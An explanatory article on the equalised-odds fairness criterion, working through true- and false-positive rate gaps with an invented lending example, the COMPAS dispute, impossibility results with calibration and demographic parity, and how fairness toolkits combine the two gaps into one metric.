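# Equalised odds: equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups, and how to combine the two gaps in one objective

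## What are error rates, and when are they equal across groups?

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion for systems that sort people into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. A system satisfies it when people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a positive decision, whichever group they belong to. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the term in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), and researchers have since discussed it in lending, hiring, medical diagnosis and pre-trial detention. The groups are usually defined by characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as race, sex or age.

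Most of these systems reach a decision in two steps. A model first gives each person a score that rises with the likelihood of the outcome. Whoever runs the system then sets a threshold, and the decision is positive for scores above it and negative for scores below it. A score can also come from a simple formula, without machine learning. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of the body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. A threshold of 30 turns it into a yes-or-no judgement about diabetes risk. The index has a group problem of its own, since it tends to be too high for tall people. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the score is an accurate probability and both kinds are equally harmful, the best threshold is 1/2. If a wrong "yes" is worse than a wrong "no", the threshold should be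 higher.

### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and later learns who repays and who defaults. Repaying is the positive label, and approval is the positive decision. In this invented example, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B repay. Comparing each decision with the true label gives four possible outcomes. If the lender uses the same middle threshold for everyone, the counts are as follows.

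| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive (TP): repays, approved | 400 | 120 |
| False negative (FN): repays, refused | 100 | 80 |
| False positive (FP): defaults, approved | 100 | 120 |
| True negative (TN): defaults, refused | 400 | 680 |

Four rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) ÷ whole group | 500/1,000 = 0.50 | 200/1,000 = 0.20 |
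| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 400/500 = 0.80 | 120/200 = 0.60 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 100/500 = 0.20 | 120/800 = 0.15 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 400/500 = 0.80 | 120/240 = 0.50 |

The false-negative rate is 1 minus the TPR, so equal TPRs mean equal false-negative rates. Each gap is group A's rate minus group B's, which is 0.20 for the TPR and 0.05 for the FPR.

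Group B has more false positives than group A, 120 against 100, but a lower FPR, because the FPR divides false positives by the number of applicants who would default, and group B has 800 of them. The PPV is instead a share of the applicants whom the lender approved. Half of the approved applicants in group B default, so its PPV is 50%.

That poor figure has more to do with the base rate than with the lender's errors. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, write the PPV in terms of the other three rates, with π for the base rate:

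PPV = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If group B's base rate rose from 0.20 to 0.50 while its TPR and FPR stayed fixed, its PPV would rise from 0.50 to 0.80, equal to group A's. The share of group B that the lender approves, which is the denominator of the formula, would also rise, from 24% to 37.5%. Asiaee and Aryan describe a hospital whose classifier satisfied equalised odds on 2019 data before a disease became more common in one group of patients. The TPR and FPR don't change in the later population, and so remain equal across groups, provided that the sick and the healthy in each group still look the same to the model. If the disease now causes different symptoms, the old rates no longer hold.

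A change of threshold moves both error rates at once. A lower bar lets through more repayers and more defaulters; a higher one cuts both. Plotting the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name from signal processing). Each group has its own. Three points on each curve are enough here:

| Shared threshold | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) | TPR gap | FPR gap |
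|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | (0.10, 0.60) | (0.05, 0.40) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Middle | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.15, 0.60) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Low | (0.50, 0.95) | (0.40, 0.80) | 0.15 | 0.10 |

None of the three closes either gap. The lender can approve 80% of repayers in group A while approving 20% of defaulters. To approve 80% of repayers in group B, it has to approve 40% of defaulters, so in this part of the range the score separates repayers from defaulters less well than in group A.

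### Equalised odds and its two halves

Under Hardt and colleagues' definition of equalised odds, the decision must be independent of the group once the true label is fixed. Group and decision may still be associated, but only through their association with the label. Let Ŷ be the decision, Y the true label and G the group. A yes-or-no decision then has to satisfy two equations.

- Equal TPR: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)
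- Equal FPR: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Equal TPR alone is called equal opportunity, a criterion also from Hardt and colleagues. Equal FPR alone is called predictive equality. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail, where it would require that, among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released, courts detain the same share of each racial group.

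Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, imagine a bank that preselects mortgage applications. Of 6,000 older applicants with long careers, 2,000 repay on time, and of 2,000 younger applicants, 200 do. In one of the settings they work through, the bank preselects 1,400 of the 2,000 older repayers and 140 of the 200 younger ones, a true-positive rate of 70% for both groups. It also preselects 1,200 of the 4,000 older non-repayers and 540 of the 1,800 younger ones, a false-positive rate of 30% for both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. It fails demographic parity, which requires the same share of each group to get a positive decision regardless of the true labels, because it preselects 43% of the older group and 34% of the younger.

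A classifier can satisfy one half of equalised odds and fail the other. In a hiring example from *Machine learning fairness notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020), the employer accepts half of the qualified women and half of the qualified men, so the true-positive rates are equal and equal opportunity holds. But it also accepts 94 of 95 unqualified men and rejects the only unqualified woman. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of the opposite failure, using three hypothetical classifiers that decide which of six pedestrians the police should stop for carrying a weapon. One of them stops every unarmed person, so the FPR is 1 for both sexes, but it stops all the armed men and only half of the armed women.

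Another of the three satisfies equalised odds but performs terribly, stopping every unarmed person and missing half of the armed ones among both men and women. A classifier can satisfy equalised odds whether its error rates are high or low, as long as they are the same in every group. A rule that refuses everybody satisfies it, with a TPR and an FPR of zero in every group, and so does a perfect classifier.

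Zafar and colleagues, working at the same time as Hardt's group, call unequal error rates "disparate mistreatment". Their term is somewhat broader, since it also covers differences in the overall error rate and in error rates among cases given the same decision, such as the share of positive decisions that are wrong. Equalised odds has other names too. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call the general condition "separation", and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses the term "error rate balance".

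Neither equal accuracy nor equalised odds implies the other. The lender above makes 200 mistakes in each group, so it is 80% accurate for both, but it has a TPR gap of 0.20. Now suppose both groups have a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, with base rates of 0.50 and 0.20. Equalised odds holds, but accuracy is 85% in the first group and 88% in the second. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing the two criteria, but it also describes equalised odds as strictly stronger than equal accuracy, which is not true in general when base rates differ.

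An auditor can check for equalised odds without access to the model, using only each person's group, decision and true label. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious". They also consider this a limitation, because models that work in different ways can produce the same combinations of group, decision and label. Exact equality is rare in real data, so in practice people set a maximum difference they will tolerate, as Grazioso and colleagues note. Because equalised odds involves two gaps, people often combine them into one number before setting that limit.

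### One threshold or all of them

Equalised odds can also be defined for the score itself, which is much more demanding than requiring it for decisions at a given threshold. A score satisfies equalised odds when, among people with the same true label, scores have the same distribution in every group. Any threshold then gives equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups. For example, if repayers' scores follow the same distribution in both groups, the share of repayers above any threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.9, is the same in both. The same is true for defaulters.

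The reverse does not hold. Equal rates at a threshold of 0.5 show only that the same share of repayers, and the same share of defaulters, score above 0.5 in each group. Suppose 60% of repayers in both groups score above 0.5, but most of those in one group score just above it and most of those in the other score near 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would then create a gap in true-positive rates. This matters whenever the operator might move the threshold later. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) calls equal rates at every threshold "threshold invariant" equalised odds. Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2024), in *FROC*, relax this condition, requiring only that the two groups' ROC curves stay within a chosen distance of each other along their whole length.

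ROC curves can reveal differences in error rates between groups, but curves that coincide do not guarantee equalised odds. *Plotting ROC curves by sensitive feature*, in the documentation of the fairness toolkit Fairlearn, recommends drawing one curve per group and explains that curves coincide when the model ranks the two classes equally well in every group. If everyone in group B gets ten extra points, the ranking within the group and its curve stay the same. But each point on the curve now belongs to a threshold ten points higher, so a shared cut-off approves more people in group B than before. Hardt and colleagues therefore distinguish "matching" curves, which have the same shape, from "identical" curves, which also agree at every threshold. Only identical curves show that the score satisfies equalised odds.

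*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) states that when two groups' curves never touch between the endpoints, a single threshold can satisfy equalised odds only by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone. Where the curves do touch, a shared threshold works only if both groups reach the common point at the same score. Otherwise, the operator needs different thresholds for different groups or some randomness in the decisions.

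A real score can have unequal error rates at every cut-off that anyone would use. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to rate how likely a defendant is to re-offend. Chouldechova compared its error rates for Black and white defendants and found that both the false-positive and false-negative rates differed between the two groups across the range of cut-offs for "high risk", so an unlucky choice of cut-off cannot explain the gaps.

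### When a positive decision is a burden

For the lender, a positive decision means granting a loan, but "positive" is a technical term and doesn't imply a good outcome. The people with the clearest grievance are the repayers who are refused, who make up 20% of repayers in group A and 40% in group B. The TPR gap measures the resulting disadvantage to group B's repayers. The FPR gap means that defaulters in group A get loans slightly more often, which in a sense benefits them, though a loan that ends in default can also hurt the borrower.

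The same counts could also describe police stops, where the positive label means that a person is carrying an illegal weapon and the positive decision is a stop. Unarmed people who are stopped have the clearest grievance. The police stop 20% of unarmed people in group A and 15% in group B, so group A is now worse off. The TPR gap is larger, and it means that the police miss armed people more often in group B. Whether this harms group B depends on who lives near those armed people, and the neighbours are not counted in the table.

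A common rule of thumb, which Makhlouf and colleagues recommend, is therefore to use equal opportunity where people want the positive decision, as in hiring or admissions, and predictive equality where they want to avoid it, as in firing or criminal risk assessment. *Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for auditing models, makes much the same distinction between "assistive" and "punitive" uses. The rule is a reasonable start, but it leaves out third parties, such as the victims of a crime that a stop would have prevented.

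Which rate shows the larger gap also depends on which outcome is coded as positive. Lenders often code default, not repayment, as the positive class, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this a frequent source of confusion. If we recode the lender's table that way, a positive decision is a refusal. The FPR is then the share of repayers whom the lender refuses, 0.20 in group A and 0.40 in group B, while the TPRs are 0.80 and 0.85. The large gap has moved from the TPR to the FPR, although the lender's decisions are the same. Recoding doesn't change whether equalised odds holds, but it swaps equal opportunity and predictive equality, so a report of "the FPR gap" means little unless the reader knows what counts as positive.

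The error that matters most can depend on how a prediction is used. Courts use forecasts of re-offending to detain people. *Case Study* (2020) concerns a programme that uses such forecasts to offer social services, so it fails people who needed help but were not offered it. The false-negative rate measures this failure, but a small programme misses nearly everyone in every group. If it reaches 2% of those who will re-offend in one group and 1% in another, the false-negative rates are 0.98 and 0.99, which are almost equal even though those in the first group are twice as likely to get help. The study therefore compares groups by the ratio of their true-positive rates.

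## Why ask for equal error rates, and what do they conflict with?

The basic argument for equalised odds is that people with the same outcome should be treated alike, whatever their group. Two applicants who would both repay have equally good claims to a loan, so a lender should not be more likely to refuse one of them because of that applicant's group. Likewise, a court should not be more likely to detain one of two harmless defendants because of that defendant's group.

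According to Hardt and colleagues, another advantage of equalised odds is that it never rules out a perfect predictor. If the lender approved exactly the people who would repay, it would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Demographic parity would forbid this because the approval rates differ, but it would allow a lender to choose carefully in group A and at random in group B, as long as it approved the same share of each.

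They also argue that equalised odds gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions for the group it predicts less well. Both groups must have the same FPR and TPR, so the lender can't do better in group A than its score allows in group B. At the middle threshold, group B has an FPR of 0.15 and a TPR of 0.60, while group A has an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.80. The lender can bring group A to group B's rates by refusing a random quarter of the group A applicants it used to approve. It then approves 300 repayers in group A instead of 400, and 75 defaulters instead of 100. If it later found data that predicted repayment as well in group B as in group A, it could go back to approving 400 repayers. It would have this incentive even if group B were tiny, whereas a lender that only maximises profit has little reason to study a small group.

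Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would lose under different fairness rules. They assumed that the lender profits only from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Profit is highest when each racial group has its own score threshold. A single threshold for everyone keeps 99.3% of that maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Losing a fifth of its profit under equalised odds gives a lender a strong reason to look for better data, but the calculation doesn't show that it would find any.

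Borrowers can lose out as well as the lender. In the example, 100 repayers in group A are denied loans they would have had, and nobody in group B gains one. Closing a gap this way, by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other, is called levelling down. In the credit data, equalised odds also led to more cautious lending than equal opportunity did, which made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group.

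Hardt and colleagues also concede that unequal error rates don't prove discrimination. They construct two cases with identical statistics. In one, the score combines a relevant feature, such as a driving record, with a stand-in for race, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which predicts repayment directly and differs between the groups. Only the first looks like racial profiling, but both scores fail equalised odds in the same way. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a gap as a reason to investigate.

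### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over error rates concerns COMPAS, a score that predicts re-offending. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the developer labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica counted medium and high scores as "higher risk", which is the positive decision here.

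| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-offended, higher risk (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Re-offended, low risk (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Did not re-offend, higher risk (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Did not re-offend, low risk (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False-negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

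Among people who did not re-offend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label. Among people who did re-offend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to get a low-risk label.

The developer, Northpointe (now equivant), analysed the same data, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its defence rested on predictive parity, an equal PPV in each group. A higher-risk label was about as likely to be right for a Black defendant as for a white one (63% against 59%). Northpointe also complained that counting medium scores as well as high ones inflated the false-positive rate. That is true, but when ProPublica counted only high scores, the rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so the ratio between them grew.

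ProPublica answered that the tool looks different to defendants, particularly those it wrongly labels as future criminals. A judge who sees the score wants to know how likely the person is to re-offend, which the PPV measures. A defendant who is not going to re-offend has more reason to care about the FPR.

One of the replies, ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, contains a mistake. It notes that the likelihood ratio, which is the TPR divided by the FPR, is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. It concludes that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to re-offend than a Black defendant with a higher score. But in ProPublica's own table, the re-offending rate among defendants with higher scores is 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. The likelihood ratio measures how much a higher-risk label raises the odds of re-offending. The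 label raised the odds more for white defendants, but from a lower starting point.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in how ProPublica built its data set inflated the two-year re-offending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, but it changes the predictive values. If the overall TPR and FPR stay the same, the corrected base rate lowers the overall PPV from 0.61 to about 0.52.

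In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates could lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a court gives everyone rated high-risk the maximum sentence in some range and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not re-offend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the width of the range times the FPR gap. With a range of 0 to 12 months and ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not re-offend would serve 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who would not re-offend. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the FPR gap. Among people who did not re-offend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

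### Why equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict

Both sides had their main figures right, and the difference in base rates made some disagreement between the two criteria unavoidable. The reason lies in the earlier formula for the PPV. With p for the base rate, that formula gives the ratio of wrong to right positive decisions as

(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV = FP ÷ TP = [FPR × (1 − p)] ÷ [TPR × p]

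Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

Suppose that two groups have the same TPR and the same PPV. The last two factors are then equal, and the FPRs can differ only through p ÷ (1 − p), the odds that a member of the group is positive. If the base rates differ, so do the FPRs, except when there are no false positives, so that the PPV is 1 in both groups, or in the degenerate case where the classifier finds no true positives.

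The first exception does not require perfect prediction, because a classifier with no false positives can still miss many true cases. This exception no longer holds if the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative decisions that are correct, must also be equal across groups. Only a classifier that is right about everybody or wrong about everybody can then meet all the conditions.

With both of the lender's groups at (0.15, 0.60), the identity gives:

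| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| p ÷ (1 − p) | 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1 | 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 |
| PPV | 300/375 = 0.80 | 120/240 = 0.50 |
| (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV | 0.25 | 1 |
| FPR | 1 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 | 0.25 × 1 × 0.60 = 0.15 |

To raise group B's PPV to 0.80 while still approving 60% of its repayers, the lender would need an FPR of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.0375 in that group. The lender's score isn't accurate enough for that, since even at an FPR of 0.05 the lender would approve only 40% of group B's repayers.

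Chouldechova lists three ways to handle the conflict: let the false-negative rates differ, let the false-positive rates differ, or let the PPVs differ. Under the first option, COMPAS's false-negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70% to give them the same PPV and FPR as white defendants. Under the third, Black defendants could have the error rates that white defendants have now, and by the identity their PPV would be 0.70, against 0.59 for white defendants. Chouldechova leans towards this option, at least in some cases, and finds that allowing even a small difference in PPV makes a wide range of error rates possible. However, a judge who knows a defendant's race would then have reason to interpret the same label differently for Black and white defendants.

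### Calibrated scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a related result about three conditions on scores, with no threshold involved.

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who get a score of 0.7, 70% are positive, and the same holds for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are truly positive have the same average score in both groups.
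- Balance for the negative class: people who are truly negative have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration matters because, without it, a decision maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. The two balance conditions resemble equal error rates, but they compare average scores instead of the share of people above a cut-off. Kleinberg and colleagues show that all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

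A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate, p. Call the average score of the positives x and that of the negatives y. Then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which means that

y = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − x)

Suppose the lender has a calibrated score and repayers average 0.70 in both groups. Defaulters must then average 0.30 in group A but 0.075 in group B. When base rates differ, the groups can have the same average score for repayers and the same average score for defaulters only if repayers average 1 and defaulters average 0, which is perfect prediction.

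The result also holds approximately. If all three conditions nearly hold, then prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. This also applies when a human assigns the scores. Dropping one condition can remove the conflict. *On Fairness and Calibration*, by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, shows that calibration is compatible with a single error constraint, such as equal false-negative rates.

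Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity, because a calibrated score can have unequal PPVs at a given threshold. Suppose most people above a threshold of 0.5 score near 0.9 in one group and near 0.6 in the other. The PPVs will be close to 0.9 and 0.6, even though the score is calibrated in both groups. COMPAS scores aren't probabilities, so Chouldechova tests a weaker version of calibration, in which people with the same score re-offend at the same rate in each group. COMPAS approximately satisfies this condition.

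### Demographic parity

Equalised odds also conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ. Bargh and colleagues start from the share of a group that gets a positive decision, which is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If the two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their shares differ by

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

For the lender at (0.15, 0.60), the gap in approval rates is 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135, the difference between approving 37.5% of group A and 24% of group B. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. If the TPR equals the FPR, repayers are no more likely to get a loan than defaulters, so the lender would do just as well approving applicants at random.

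In the mortgage example, the bank can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds by preselecting 30% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each age group. A useful model that keeps demographic parity can't also satisfy equalised odds. One such model preselects 30% of each age group and 70% of the repayers in each, but its false-positive rate is 10% for older applicants and 25.6% for younger ones.

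This matters for audits because auditors can check demographic parity without knowing anyone's true outcome. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends such a check for systems that select people for closer investigation. Bargh and colleagues warn that a system can pass it with unequal error rates, or fail it with equal ones, and they advise auditors to look at base rates first. Their analysis assumes that the labels are trustworthy. That is reasonable for loan repayment records, but much less so for past hiring decisions, which may have been discriminatory.

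### Ways around the conflict

One option the proofs leave open is to require calibration for the score and equalised odds for the decision. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a calibrated score can produce equal error rates at a single cut-off, provided that in every group the PPV is at least as high as the cut-off and the NPV is higher than 1 minus the cut-off.

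The lender can do this at a cut-off of 0.5. It starts from decisions at (0.15, 0.60) in both groups, then gives each person a score equal to the repayment rate of everyone in their group who got the same decision.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New score if approved | 300/375 = 0.80 | 120/240 = 0.50 |
| New score if refused | 200/625 = 0.32 | 80/760 = 0.11 |

These scores are calibrated, and approving everyone with a score of at least 0.5 reproduces the equal error rates. A cut-off of 0.6 would make the error rates unequal, because the lender would refuse all of group B. The PPVs are still unequal, and repayers still have a higher average score in group A than in group B, which is consistent with both impossibility results. The new scores contain less information than the old ones, since they take only two values in each group. Reich and Vijaykumar's method can use finer scores,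 and on the COMPAS data it removed the error gaps while keeping the scores calibrated. Better data raise both groups' ROC curves, which makes the conditions easier to meet.

Another approach is to leave some cases undecided. In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) pass some cases to a separate process, such as a more careful human review. They choose these cases so that the scores of the remaining people have the same distribution in each group. If the score is calibrated, the remaining people also have the same base rate across groups, so one threshold gives both groups the same PPV, NPV, FPR and FNR.

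When Canetti and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS data, they could defer only white defendants, only Black defendants, or an equal share of each. The equal share is the fraction of the two score distributions that doesn't overlap, which Chouldechova puts at 24.5%. About a quarter of the cases in each group would therefore go to the second process, including some that the model could have decided with confidence. The guarantee covers only the cases that the model still decides. When the second process's decisions are counted too, the four measures can't all be equal. Canetti and colleagues suggest that the whole procedure might still be considered fair if the second process never errs, but on grounds other than equal statistics.

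In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) try to change the base rates. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a rule, such as paying their taxes, and the cost of complying varies from person to person. A favourable decision is worth an amount r, which they call the stakes. Complying raises a person's chance of that decision from the FPR to the TPR, so people comply if their cost is no more than r × (TPR − FPR). An institution can equalise the error rates, then set r separately for each group so that the same share of each group complies. This makes the base rates equal, so the groups also have equal PPVs and satisfy demographic parity.

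In one of their examples, the cost of compliance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the mean is 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. Without a reward, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply. A reward of 1 ÷ (TPR − FPR) for group Y alone raises its compliance to 50%. At the lender's error rates, that reward is about 2.2, more than twice group Y's average cost of compliance. But the same decision then has different consequences for the two groups.

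This assumes that people know how the system treats them and can change the outcome it tries to predict. Penn and Patty think it suits tax compliance or eligibility for benefits, but not medical diagnosis or a criminal record, which people can't change in response to a reward. The institution would also need a good idea of what compliance costs each group, but those costs are private in the model.

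Equal stakes can sometimes equalise the base rates. If compliance is costlier across the whole range in one group, as in the example above, only unequal stakes will do so. If the two cost distributions cross, some common value of r will work, though it is not always desirable. For example, when costs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in group X, and a mean and standard deviation of 1 in group Y, a common reward brings compliance to 84% in both groups. But if group Y's mean is −1 instead, most of its members would comply without a reward, and equal stakes equalise the base rates only if the institution penalises compliance, which lowers it to 16% in both groups.

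## How can two gaps be reported as one number?

Auditors and software toolkits combine the TPR gap and the FPR gap in several ways, which can disagree about which of two models is fairer. Let t be the TPR gap and f the FPR gap, each of them group A's rate minus group B's. At the middle threshold the lender has t = 0.20 and f = 0.05, which gives:

- Signed average odds difference: ½(t + f) = 0.125
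- Average absolute odds difference: ½(|t| + |f|) = 0.125
- Larger gap: max(|t|, |f|) = 0.20
- Euclidean distance: √(t² + f²) = √0.0425 ≈ 0.206

The Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two groups' points on the ROC plot. The word "odds" in the names of these measures is misleading, because odds in statistics are a probability divided by its complement, p ÷ (1 − p), while these measures use plain rates.

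### What the toolkits report

IBM's open-source toolkit AIF360 has a separate function for each of the first three summaries. Fairlearn has one function, which returns the larger gap by default and the average absolute gap if the user asks for the mean. MathWorks includes the average absolute gap in MATLAB. None of the three tools offers the Euclidean distance as a measure of equalised odds.

| Toolkit | Name of the measure | What it returns | Lender |
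|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | average_odds_difference | Signed average | −0.125 |
| AIF360 | average_abs_odds_difference | Average absolute gap | 0.125 |
| AIF360 | equalized_odds_difference | Larger gap | 0.20 |
| Fairlearn | equalized_odds_difference (default) | Larger gap | 0.20 |
| Fairlearn | equalized_odds_difference (mean) | Average absolute gap | 0.125 |
| MathWorks | AverageAbsoluteOddsDifference | Average absolute gap | 0.125 |

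The first row has a minus sign because AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's rates from the unprivileged group's, and group B is the unprivileged one here. The names are easy to mix up, and AIF360's second interface, which follows scikit-learn conventions, calls the absolute version average_odds_error.

MATLAB can also search for a threshold that keeps a fairness measure within set limits. According to MathWorks' *fairnessThresholder*, the default measure is a ratio of approval rates, so limiting the gaps in error rates requires selecting a different measure. The default limit on the average absolute gap is 0.05, and the lender's gap is well above that.

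### How the signed average can hide a disparity

The signed and absolute averages agree for the lender because group A has both the higher TPR and the higher FPR. When the gaps have opposite signs, they cancel. Suppose the lender keeps group A at (0.20, 0.80), but applies the low threshold to a random five-ninths of group B's applicants and the middle threshold to the rest. Group B's rates are then

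FPR = 4/9 × 0.15 + 5/9 × 0.40 = 0.289

TPR = 4/9 × 0.60 + 5/9 × 0.80 = 0.711

The TPR gap is +0.089 and the FPR gap is −0.089, so their signed average is zero. Yet the lender makes both kinds of mistake more often in group B. It refuses 29% of repayers in group B and 20% in group A, and it approves 29% of defaulters in group B and 20% in group A.

The signed average would even be zero for a lender that predicted perfectly in group A and tossed a coin in group B. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for much the same reason. If half of a group's members were positive, the share of the group that would get a positive decision is half the sum of its TPR and FPR. The signed average is therefore the demographic parity gap, the difference in approval rates, that the lender would have if both groups had a base rate of 50%.

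*FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) treats a signed average of zero as only a partial condition for equalised odds, which holds if the TPRs are also equal. Its method gives positive and negative examples the same total weight within each group of the training data. This guarantees a signed average of zero on those data if it is calculated from the model's scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions.

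AIF360's documentation is less careful. It states that a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds" for both the signed and absolute versions, but this is true only of the absolute version. In April 2024 a user complained in AIF360's *Issues* that the signed metric is "wrongly represented as an equalized odds relaxation". Another toolkit, Holistic AI, describes signed averages between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable in its documentation for *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff*. That range would include the lender that tosses a coin in group B.

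Fairlearn's maintainers noticed the cancellation when a contributor proposed adding an average to the library. In the public discussion, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, they settled on absolute values and kept the larger gap as the default. One participant was uneasy about any average because a very low FPR could "make up" for a very high false-negative rate, and advised calculating the two separately.

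Toolkits can also use the same name for formulas that cancel in opposite cases. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, which documents the Jurity toolkit, defines "average odds" as ½(f − t), with the sign of the TPR term reversed. This is zero when one group's TPR and FPR are both higher by the same amount, which is nearly the case for COMPAS. In ProPublica's figures, the FPR is 21.4 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the TPR is 19.7 points higher. Fidelity's formula gives about 0.008, while AIF360's signed average has an absolute value of 0.206.

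### Average gap or larger gap?

Absolute values prevent cancellation, but there is still a choice between the average gap and the larger one. Call the average m and the larger gap M. Neither gap exceeds M, so their average can't exceed M either. Neither gap is negative, so their sum, which is 2m, is at least M. Therefore

m ≤ M ≤ 2m

The average equals the larger gap when the two gaps are the same size, and is half of it when one gap is zero. The Euclidean distance lies between the larger gap and twice the average. All three measures are therefore zero only when equalised odds holds exactly. If one model's average gap is less than half of another's, its larger gap must also be smaller than the other model's larger gap.

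When the averages are closer than that, the two measures can rank models differently. At the lender's low shared threshold, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.10. Their average is 0.125, the same as at the middle threshold, but the larger gap is 0.15 instead of 0.20. If the FPR gap at the low threshold were 0.12 instead of 0.10, the low threshold would be worse than the middle one on the average but better on the larger gap. The measures disagree whenever switching models shrinks the larger gap by less than it widens the smaller one.

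The same thing happens with real data in an example from MathWorks, where a decision tree predicts which people in a US census data set earn more than $50,000. The gaps below are relative to people aged 30 to 44.

| Age | TPR | FPR | Average absolute gap | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–44 | 0.455 | 0.089 | 0 | 0 |
| Under 30 | 0.413 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| 45–59 | 0.516 | 0.086 | 0.032 | 0.061 |

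The under-30s have the greatest disparity if we average the two gaps, but people aged 45 to 59 do if we use only the larger gap, even though their FPR is almost the same as the reference group's.

Readers also can't tell from the larger gap alone which error it measures. One model in *Fairness-Aware Classification*, a programming tutorial, predicts re-offending from the COMPAS data, and Fairlearn's function gives it a value of 0.23. This is the gap in false-negative rates, 40% for Black defendants and 63% for white defendants. The smaller gap in false-positive rates, 27.5% and 15.1%, doesn't affect the result, although false positives are the errors that could keep harmless people in jail before trial.

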